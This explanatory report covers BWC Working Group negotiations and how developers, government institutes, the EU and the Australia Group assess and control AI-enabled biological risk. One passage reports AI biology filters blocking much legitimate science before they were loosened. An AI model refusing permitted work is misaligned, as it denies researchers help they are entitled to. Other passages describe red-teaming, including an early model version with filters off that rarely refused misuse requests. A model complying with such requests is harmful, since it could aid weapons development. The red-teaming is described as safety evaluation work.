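# The Biological Weapons Convention Working Group and the wider governance of AI-enabled biological risk

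## The Convention, its Working Group and what they are deciding about AI

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty, in force since 1975, that bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. Its members, the states parties, make the main decisions about the treaty at a Review Conference roughly every five years. They also meet for a few days each year at a Meeting of States Parties, whose powers they still dispute. Since 2023 a Working Group open to all states parties has been negotiating how to strengthen the treaty. Over the same period, governments, AI companies and health bodies have begun to deal with AI-enabled biological risk, mostly outside the BWC. This is the risk that AI helps someone to design, make or use a harmful biological agent. The Working Group is relevant to that risk mainly because it is designing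 the treaty's first permanent source of scientific advice, through which the states parties would most naturally consider AI.

### What the treaty requires and what it lacks

Under Article I, states parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them. Article III forbids states parties to transfer any of these items to anyone, or to help any state or international organisation acquire them. Article IV requires each government to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its own territory. Article X, by contrast, commits states parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology.

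Article I bans biological agents based on their intended purpose rather than listing forbidden ones. Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie explains in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the criterion keeps the ban relevant whatever science produces, including pathogens not yet discovered. Article I also covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus whose genome an AI model composed has the same legal standing as one from a bat or a laboratory freezer. The Convention lets a laboratory hold such a virus in quantities suitable for vaccine work but bans holding any amount for weapons.

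The treaty is harder to apply to the model that designed the virus, because software is neither an agent nor a toxin, and almost any model that can propose a viral genome also has peaceful uses. Guthrie reads the criterion as covering materials and technologies far beyond what most people would call a weapon, but a test of purpose is hard to apply to a tool with many purposes. The treaty also binds only governments, so it affects AI companies and individual users only through whatever national laws governments have passed under Article IV.

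The larger weakness is the lack of institutions to support these rules. In a message of 7 December 2026, summarised in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the treaty has no permanent body to assess science and technology, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance. Governments tried to negotiate a legally binding verification protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Instead of undergoing inspections, states parties exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on relevant facilities and activities. The treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has four full-time posts, and funding for one of them has been agreed only to 2027.

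### The Working Group's mandate

The Ninth Review Conference set up the Working Group in 2022. Its president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, later described the decision, in remarks that a United Nations transcript records, as the end of a 21-year deadlock. The full mandate appears in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October. It asks for "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" on seven topics:

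- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, the article on helping a country that a violation of the treaty has put in danger
- organisation, institutions and money

The conference separately asked for recommendations on two new standing arrangements: a science and technology mechanism to advise states parties, and a cooperation mechanism to put Article X into practice. Some delegations insist on equal prominence for the two, and in August 2026 negotiators reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on them would mirror each other. A government that cares only about scientific advice on AI must therefore also settle arguments about a development fund.

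The group works by consensus, so any delegation can block the report. To track progress, the chair, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer, marks text in the draft green if delegates have agreed it in formal session and yellow if they have agreed it in informal talks. The rest stays white. Delegations are not committed to any of the text, even the green parts, until the group adopts the whole report.

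The Working Group has been short of time throughout. The Review Conference allotted it fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish, preferably before the end of 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) records that the December 2025 session closed without a final report. The group then added a session in February 2026, using days taken from its August meeting.

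### How the science and technology mechanism would work

The October 2025 draft sets out the design in full, though delegates have since reworked parts of it. The mechanism would be advisory, with no authority over policy. Each state party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year to study its topics and write a broad review. A Reporting Committee of 25 experts would consider that review in two three-day meetings and write findings and recommendations. Together, the two bodies would have ten funded meeting days a year to cover everything in the life sciences that might matter to the treaty.

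The Review Conference would choose the 25 members from government nominees, seeking a range of specialisms and regions and a balance of men and women. Only citizens of states parties would be eligible. The draft describes the members as eminent people from universities, research institutes, biological industry companies and defence organisations. That list does not include AI companies, though the chair of a temporary working group could invite specialists from industry more generally. Members would serve as individuals rather than represent their governments, but this would protect them from instructions more than it would widen the choice of experts, since governments would nominate every candidate.

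Members would also declare conflicts of interest. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August delegates asked what should happen if a member failed to declare one, and whether the nominating government would share the blame. They did not settle either question. Guthrie, who has made such declarations as a committee member, thinks experts take them seriously because their reputation and future funding are at risk.

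The most important step for AI is getting onto the agenda. Under the October 2025 text, the Review Conference or a special conference picks broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties may assign narrower topics within them. In August 2026, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, Meyer read out wording under which the Review Group would discuss the Review Conference's topics and "any additional topic approved by state parties". Delegates provisionally agreed the main paragraph on topics three days later. If AI were absent from the conference's list in 2027, states parties would have to approve adding it later, and they have yet to agree how much the annual meeting may decide on their behalf.

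The mechanism could use a temporary working group of up to 15 people, some from outside its membership, for a narrow technical question. Under the October 2025 draft, the Reporting Committee recommends such a group, the mechanism's chair proposes it to states parties, and it goes ahead if there is money and none of them objects in writing. One government could therefore block a working group on AI. In February 2026, some delegations wanted only Review Conferences to be able to create these groups, while others warned that five-year waits would leave the mechanism unable to respond to events. By August, they had agreed that groups "may be established for a specific time".

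Delegates also disagreed over who should receive the committee's reports. The original draft sent them to the annual Meeting of States Parties. Russia wanted the advice to go to the Review Conference, and Iran wanted it to pass through the Review Group first. The United Kingdom replied that saving up five annual reports for one conference "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". Pakistan brokered a compromise, now green, under which the Review Group reports to states parties every year and the Review Conference receives a five-year compilation to consider. Governments would get yearly advice on a fast-changing field, but the text gives them no yearly occasion to act on it together.

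The closest model is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical weapons treaty. The Board also has 25 members who serve as individuals. The OPCW's Director-General appoints them from governments' nominees and can set up temporary working groups in consultation with the Board. The BWC has no such official, so its states parties have to make comparable choices themselves. One of the Board's temporary working groups has already studied AI and delivered its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. In a later presentation, the OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group described its assessment as purely scientific and technical, and left political considerations to the Director-General and member states.

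Whether BWC experts could keep the same distance depends partly on the consensus rule. The October 2025 draft requires consensus for their reports too, though the reports would include minority views. In February, many of the delegations that favoured consensus reports accepted that a report could set out differing expert opinions side by side. That would be workable, but letting one expert veto a finding on AI-designed viruses would be much worse than having no consensus rule.

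### Where AI appears in the draft

The October 2025 draft does not use the words "artificial intelligence" in its recommended measures or in its terms of reference for the two mechanisms. The nearest phrase is "emerging and converging technologies". For these technologies, the draft encourages "continuous vigilance", voluntary horizon-scanning and the sharing of national experience. It also asks governments to consider their own circumstances and relevant international instruments when they write measures against misuse. The science mechanism's remit covers developments that pose a significant risk, developments that could help the treaty, and how governments and international bodies regulate science.

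That wording is general enough to cover AI and, like Article I's test of purpose, does not go out of date. But it does not require the mechanism to look at AI early, or at all.

Several specialists proposed ways to close that gap in *Panelists' Recommendations*, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in January 2026. Cassidy Nelson recommended that states parties explicitly make the convergence of AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first broad theme, because AI models change within weeks and diplomatic cycles take years. She also wanted voluntary codes of conduct to cover AI professionals and computational biologists. She proposed counting access to cloud computing as "equipment" under Article X, and this would give poorer countries a reason to want AI on the agenda. Geoffrey Otim called for a common framework for AI tools that design biological material,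 with shared standards for safety filters, levels of access, audits and developers' duties. Sana Zakaria asked that the mechanism's findings on such tools reach governments in time to shape the assistance they request.

UNIDIR has continued its work on the question by convening dialogues on scientific advice and practical tools for the treaty, which Lopez Conte (2026) described in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*. In November, Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any strengthening measures must cover AI-enabled threats as well as threats to agriculture and materiel. In a March report, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) identified ways AI could also support the main functions of the ban, and stressed human oversight of such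 systems.

States struggle to agree even on how to refer to voluntary guidelines. The October 2025 draft "welcomes" the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Nelson considered these guidelines too focused on the laboratory. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the reference. Iran preferred to "take note" of the guidelines, and China, which had earlier wanted to "endorse" them, would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

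### The August 2026 session

Meyer opened the Ninth Session on 17 August by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said this was creating security challenges as well as opportunities for medicine, and warned that a gap could open between what science makes possible and what governments can jointly control. "Closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters," he told delegates, according to the UN transcript. He then asked them to turn yellow text green, but they ran into difficulties from the first paragraph.

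Iran had no objection to the content but declined to confirm it because related text on the cooperation mechanism was still open. The United States held back a paragraph on verification over the words "legally binding", while Russia would accept only a legally binding mechanism. Before the session, Guthrie had named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent meetings, while the vast majority were supportive. But that day the United States, France and the Netherlands also kept passages yellow.

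An old dispute over verification then delayed agreement on the science mechanism, which could advise on AI. On 18 August Russia refused to confirm several paragraphs on the mechanism, including one on the choice of its leadership, until the yellow text in the verification paragraph turned green. The United States had asked to keep that text yellow. Neither government's objection concerned AI or the paragraphs Russia was holding up.

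Small groups did better behind closed doors. By the end of the week the Implementation Support Unit calculated that 93.5% of the draft was green or yellow. The figure measures quantity of text, and the remainder holds most of the difficulty. Meyer had set aside two problems from the start: where the new bodies must decide by consensus, and what powers the annual Meeting of States Parties should have. Delegates also left open:

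- whether future verification measures should be legally binding
- how to word the commitment to regional representation and gender balance among the experts, where the United States alone declined to join a compromise
- whether donors other than states parties may pay into the cooperation fund
- what to say about governments that refuse export licences

In February delegates also disagreed over whether the text should name organisations that the science mechanism might work with, such as the World Health Organization. Some feared duplication, and others pointed out that no list could be complete. They set the paragraph aside, and the question is still open.

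### The Tenth Session and the risk of waiting until 2032

The Working Group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to the UNODA meeting page. As of 7 December, the group had not adopted its report. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that Guterres called for stronger controls in a video address that morning and warned that AI could dramatically increase the threat of biological weapons. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows on 14–16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

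If the group adopts a report in December, the Review Conference can act on it, but the mechanisms would still not start work at once. The draft describes them in their permanent form, and Meyer warned in August that states parties might approve them in 2027 and then have to wait until the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, to put them into effect. He suggested bridging steps, which the 2027 conference could include in its final document so that the new bodies start soon afterwards. Verification would take longer, because the October 2025 draft would assign it to a new working group that reports to the 2032 conference, unless states parties call a special conference sooner.

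Without a report, the 2027 conference would have no agreed recommendations to consider, and the next regular chance would come in 2032. Delegates could try to rescue the text in 2027, since so much of it is provisionally agreed, but those provisional agreements bind nobody once the package fails. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks, and some delegates have begun to wonder privately about a different forum. On his last working day in Geneva, Bencini told the group that failure would return it to "square one", meaning 2021, before the mandate existed.

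## How AI summits, national institutes and developers assess biological risk

The scientific advisers that the Working Group wants to create could draw on existing assessments of AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already test their major models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and they publish some of their findings. Government institutes and outside specialists check some of that work, but very little of it reaches the states parties officially.

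### How developers set a threshold

A developer's safety framework is a published policy that names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits the company to protections once a model has them. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published with the model, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold (CB-1) if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. OpenAI similarly distinguishes a High level, for help with known threats, from a Critical level, for help with new ones, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for each.

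Nobody can test these thresholds directly, since that would mean letting people try to build a weapon. Companies therefore combine partial tests with judgement, and they have been more cautious about known weapons than about new ones. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help. Anthropic treats its strongest models as past the known-weapons threshold because it cannot be confident that they are below it.

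Anthropic has assessed novel-weapons risk by asking whether a model can replace a top specialist, and has so far concluded that none can. In June 2026 it called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon and materially improve its chances of success. A model can therefore be useful to a government weapons programme, the BWC's original concern, without crossing the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic can also move the threshold, as it did when it updated the definition in its *Risk Report* (2026), published with redactions in August.

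### What the tests measure

Question sets are the simplest tests. On one set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, about the same as Mythos 5 in June, while human experts averaged 0.221. The scores show that the models know a lot of virology, but the questions no longer distinguish well between model generations.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and grade what they receive. Anthropic's graders score uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Zero means no help beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and four means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, a score no expert has yet given any model. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of two, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1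 the same or lower.

These tests generally use a version of the model with its safeguards removed, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. But Anthropic suspects this version reasons somewhat worse than the released one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the results.

An uplift trial ought to give the clearest answer, because it can compare people with and without the model. Anthropic's June trials had so few participants that they could reveal a large effect but not measure it precisely. In the chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet, and the company reported significant uplift over the internet group. In the biological trial, five teams of three each had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but checking found critical gaps in all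 their plans.

Anthropic has also run a defensive exercise that avoids asking anyone to plan an attack. Biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. In June, two of the three teams led by general microbiologists beat all three teams led by plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. In September, when only five teams took part and used Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

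The company changed the tasks for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new results. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days. The tasks differed from those in June and the times are graders' guesses, so the results don't show that the model had become less useful. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model.

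Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed its decision, and he doubted that its methods would catch a sudden jump in ability. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test for novel weapons it knew of dated from May. Anthropic's reasons for its decisions are mostly qualitative. It says its models rarely produce new ideas, misjudge which details matter and present overconfident plans. Those are real weaknesses, but neither companies nor the diplomats who read their reports have an agreed scale for judging whether such weaknesses are serious enough to keep a model below the threshold.

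EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI is also trying tests closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to check whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow involving harmless organisms the model can carry out alone.

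The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found no distinct jump in biological capability but did find a flaw in the safeguards. With the external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused the requests in one misuse test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. Versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and filed its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December.

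### What crossing a threshold triggers

When Anthropic treats a model as past the known-weapons threshold, it adds real-time filters on conversations, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Although Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, it went further with that model, releasing it to the public as Claude Fable 5 with filters that passed requests for frontier biology to a weaker model. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists trust-based access among the safeguards for the company's October life-sciences model.

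The filters blocked much legitimate science. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also contribute to a weapon. By late September, Anthropic was applying the expanded safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5 too, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). A private company thus decided within weeks who may get advanced help with biology, the kind of access question that governments argue over under Article X.

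Filters also do little against a government that steals the model. Anthropic wrote in a June system card that a highly capable state, if determined, could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It did not think such states were making this a priority. BWC members have more reason than most to care about this risk, because the convention exists to restrain state programmes.

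### What government institutes add

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have voluntary agreements with leading developers for access to models before release. Institutes can draw on security-cleared specialists and classified knowledge that companies lack. They can also compare models from rival companies better than any developer can, because a developer has only outside access to its rivals' models.

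The UK institute publishes some findings of its own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible plans for a difficult virology procedure as those using only the internet. That finding is especially useful to governments because it includes a comparison group and comes from an organisation that does not sell the model. Biology is only part of the institute's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, lists the institute's tests of whether the model follows its developers' intentions and whether people can monitor its reasoning.

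Ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. They can use it to agree on methods, and its published joint exercises have covered performance in different languages, fraud, leaks of sensitive data and cybersecurity. A joint exercise on biology would be harder, since members would have to share dangerous test material as well as results. China, Russia and Iran are not members.

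Even people close to the testing often complain that evidence is scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, held with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. One participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. Several suggested publishing general findings and sending sensitive details to selected people through protected channels, but no such channel to the BWC exists.

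Governments are also setting up monitoring outside the institutes. A US policy on dangerous biological research, released in July 2026, creates a White House group to follow developments where AI and biology meet. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". The policy applies once a project plans to make such an agent and the agent falls under its definition of dangerous research. The group could help Washington understand these developments better, but it reports within the US government.

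### What the EU requires

The EU is the main jurisdiction where developers of the largest general-purpose models have a legal duty to tell a regulator about biological risk. Its AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to comply. Signatories must always assess the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also set risk levels in advance and send the EU AI Office a report on the model by the time they put it on the market. The office gained power to enforce the Act's duties on these developers in August 2026.

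Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework to meet the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI and Google have also signed the code. Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. The arrangement gives European officials information that BWC members cannot demand under the treaty. It does not give those members access to the information, because the Act requires officials to protect confidential material and has no provision for sharing it with them. The EU itself is not a party to the BWC, although all 27 of its member countries are.

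### What the summits have produced

The AI summits did much to create this system of voluntary thresholds and institutes. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, named biotechnology as an area where frontier AI raised particular concern. The UK announced its institute there, and the governments backed a scientific report on the state of AI safety. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. Ministers there spoke more directly about models that could help non-state groups make biological weapons, and named the BWC as part of the relevant international law.

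That reference is the closest the summits have come to addressing the treaty, but the ministers gave the BWC no task. They assigned no one to brief its members and asked for no test results on their behalf. Later summits moved away from the subject. The Paris declaration of February 2025 focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and the UK did not sign it. In New Delhi in February 2026, governments emphasised access, skills and economic development, with security as one theme among several.

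The *International AI Safety Report*, written by independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is probably the most useful product of the AI summits for the BWC. Its second full edition, published in February 2026, found that several developers had released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The experts were unsure how much such help would raise the real risk, since making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. They reported that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguards. The report makes no policy recommendations, so states parties could use it as shared background without endorsing anyone's proposal, but they have no procedure for receiving it.

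### The tools outside the companies' frameworks

That 3% figure covers biological AI models, which developers train on data such as genomes or protein structures. Many come from university groups that publish no safety framework and let anyone download their models. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting said that general-purpose models such as chatbots may bring more people up to a basic level of competence, while specialised biological models may extend what experts can do.

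According to Lopez Conte, the Risk Index Observatory at RAND, a US research organisation, grades specialised tools such as protein-design programs by risk, so that governments can spot the riskiest early without restricting the whole field. A 2025 index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools and placed 13 in its highest-risk group. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so their makers can no longer withdraw them or add controls that every user must accept. A grade reflects reviewers' judgement of what a tool might contribute to misuse, and does not show that anyone has succeeded in misusing it. But it gives governments without an AI institute a starting point, and it covers models that system cards will not.

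### Where the evidence has met the Convention

The clearest direct contact between AI oversight and the BWC was a 90-minute online panel on 5 February 2026. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists four speakers: Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU AI Office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, Brian Tse of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge. UNIDIR and the treaty's Implementation Support Unit organised the panel to give states parties practical options, and hoped to inform the diplomats helping the Working Group's chair on science and technology. The speakers were well chosen because they brought together European regulation, Chinese expertise and concerns from poorer countries. None came from a frontier developer or a national AI institute, the organisations that run most of the tests.

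At the August dialogues in Geneva, held alongside the Ninth Session, speakers discussed RAND's index and how such tools could support national implementation and confidence-building. Attending a side event does not commit a delegation to anything, and the index was not formally proposed in the negotiations.

Otherwise, the links are mainly through individuals. Chaudhry also wrote a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting. Tse, Cassidy Nelson and an Anthropic employee signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, and Nelson has urged the Working Group to make AI an early topic. The statement called on governments and industry to develop safeguards together but did not mention the BWC. People who know both fields can share ideas between them, but they cannot disclose a company's unpublished results, and the contact may end when they change jobs.

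### A worked example

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer runs a controlled trial and finds that novices using its new model do far better on tasks relevant to a known biological weapon than novices using the internet. Developers have mostly assumed such uplift out of caution, so strong evidence of it would be important news. The people who would hear of it, under the rules described above, are these:

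| Who learns of the result | Why the developer tells them | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company's leadership and safety staff | Its own framework | At once |
| An outside tester | A contract, if there is one | Possibly within days |
| The UK or US institute | A voluntary agreement | Usually before release |
| The EU AI Office | The AI Act and its code | By the time the model enters the EU market |
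| California's emergency services office | State law on frontier AI | In periodic summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| The public | The company's framework and state law | On release, often with details removed |
| BWC states parties | No duty | No deadline |

Legal duties to report incidents quickly would not help much. Under the EU code, a developer has between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California generally allows fifteen days, or one day if lives are in imminent danger. Both systems mainly cover things that have gone wrong, such as deaths or a stolen model, and a successful laboratory test of a dangerous ability does not count. If the company responsibly holds the model back because the result is alarming, it also postpones the disclosures tied to release, so the public could learn less about the model than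 if the result had been reassuring.

A company can choose to disclose its findings sooner. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity and announced this the next day. It could do the same in biology, but a government that relied on such a warning would depend on the company's goodwill.

If the company tells the UK institute, and British officials think other countries should know, they could contact allies privately within hours. Reaching the BWC would be slower and more awkward. Their agreement with the company may restrict what they can pass on, and the details of the trial might help a weapons programme if every state party received them. That risk is a good reason to withhold the method but a weaker reason to withhold the conclusion, since developers already publish their High ratings without explaining how to exploit the model.

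Even a cleared, harmless summary would have no obvious place to go. Governments submit confidence-building measures by 15 April each year for the previous calendar year, so a finding from March 2027 would belong in the April 2028 returns. The forms cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and national laws, but not AI models. The Implementation Support Unit could circulate a document at a government's request but has neither the staff nor the mandate to assess it. British diplomats could raise the matter at the annual Meeting of States Parties, probably nine months after the trial. They could ask for consultations sooner under Article V, but that article is mainly for governments with concerns about how the treaty is being applied, and no government in this example has broken it. The proposed science and technology mechanism could study the finding only if AI were on its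 agenda, and the developer might have replaced the model twice by then.

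## What the Australia Group and the World Health Organization contribute

The Australia Group and the World Health Organization (WHO) took up biological risk long before AI became part of it, and both influence how governments control the equipment, materials and research that a biological weapon would require. The Australia Group, an informal group of 42 countries and the European Union, coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items. The WHO, the UN's health agency, advises governments on safe and responsible laboratory work.

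### How the Australia Group works

The Australia Group first met in 1985, after a UN investigation into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war showed that Iraq had bought ingredients and equipment from Western countries. Participants extended the work to biological weapons in 1991 (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Australia is the permanent chair, and its foreign ministry provides the small secretariat. Participants decide by consensus, as the Working Group does, but they have a narrower task and more in common. Russia, China and Iran are outside the group, although Russia belongs to the three other multilateral export control groups.

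The Australia Group maintains five common control lists. Two cover chemical ingredients and chemical equipment, two cover pathogens and toxins, and one covers biological equipment with its related technology and software. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides on each export itself. For example, a French company selling a 50-litre fermenter to a laboratory in Asia applies to the French authorities for a licence, because the list covers fermenters of 20 litres or more. Under the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), officials consider who the buyer is, whether the stated use makes sense and how well the buyer's country controls its own exports. They refuse the licence if they judge that the fermenter is meant for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion.

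The group cannot overrule that decision. But if another participant has already refused an essentially identical sale to the same buyer, France must consult that government before approving its own. This rule stops a buyer from shopping around for the most lenient exporter.

The lists also influence export controls well beyond the group. The EU includes them in its own control list, which many other countries copy, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires every country to have export controls of some kind. Albania and Montenegro formally committed to the group's rules in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier.

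National technical experts first review new technologies in a standing meeting. Licensing and policy officials then decide, again by consensus, whether to change a list. The Australia Group meets only once or twice a year, but it can agree changes between meetings if no participant objects by a deadline. Brockmann finds that it has agreed on list changes more consistently than the other export control groups, but that all of them struggle with fast-moving technologies. A list entry needs a stable technical description, and governments hesitate to restrict a young industry before they know what it will produce. Many prefer to warn companies and universities informally while the technology develops.

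### What participants agreed in June 2026

The Australia Group (2026) held its annual plenary in Paris from 8 to 12 June. According to the chair's statement, participants discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks". That was a modest result, since the group had been discussing AI for some time. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) had noted such discussions the previous August and urged participants to give them priority. The 2026 statement also mentions updates to the control lists but does not connect any of them to AI.

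Participants were more definite about the BWC, backing the Working Group's chair and calling for progress on all its topics, including verification and the two proposed mechanisms. Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's Implementation Support Unit, briefed them on both mechanisms. Participants also repeated their standing offer to help any country carry out its duties under the treaty.

The same statement records concern about weapons proliferation "in and by several countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea". Russia and Iran have also been the Working Group's most persistent objectors, so the Australia Group's support is unlikely to persuade them.

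Information also flows mainly from the Working Group to the Australia Group. Feakes could tell the Australia Group about the Working Group's negotiations because they are largely public. The Australia Group publishes its lists and guidelines but keeps its risk assessments and licence refusals confidential, so its experts' analysis of AI does not reach most BWC states parties. Confidentiality protects the intelligence and company secrets that the assessments may contain, but it also means that the official experts with the most practical experience of controlling biological technology advise only 42 governments and the EU.

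### Could the lists cover an openly published model?

Suppose a university in an Australia Group country trains a biological AI model that can propose new viral genomes. It plans to post the model's weights online. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers.

The most promising control is the single software entry in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025). It covers software for machines that synthesise or assemble DNA, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Software Capable of Contributing to Biological Weapons Proliferation* traces the entry to a group decision of August 2021, which the United States then put into its own law. The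 decision shows that participants can agree to control biological software. But the entry probably would not apply to the university's model, which only proposes sequences and does not run a synthesiser. It is also unclear whether the model's weights count as software, because the list defines software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions, and weights are numbers that a program uses.

The controls on "technology" are broader. They cover specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and sending that information abroad electronically counts as an export. If the university emailed a foreign colleague a model specialised in producing a listed virus, it might need a licence. A general model would be much harder to classify as controlled technology because it is not specific to any listed agent. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) identified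 a related weakness, which is that the group lists pathogens by name, while design tools may produce harmful agents that resemble nothing on the list.

Even if one of these controls did apply, open publication would remove it. The Australia Group exempts software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that people may pass it on without restriction. A copyright notice does not change this. The exemption protects ordinary science, since researchers could hardly publish if every paper needed an export licence. For AI models, the awkward result is that a university may need licences to release weights only to approved researchers who are forbidden to share copies, but would not need them to release the weights to everyone.

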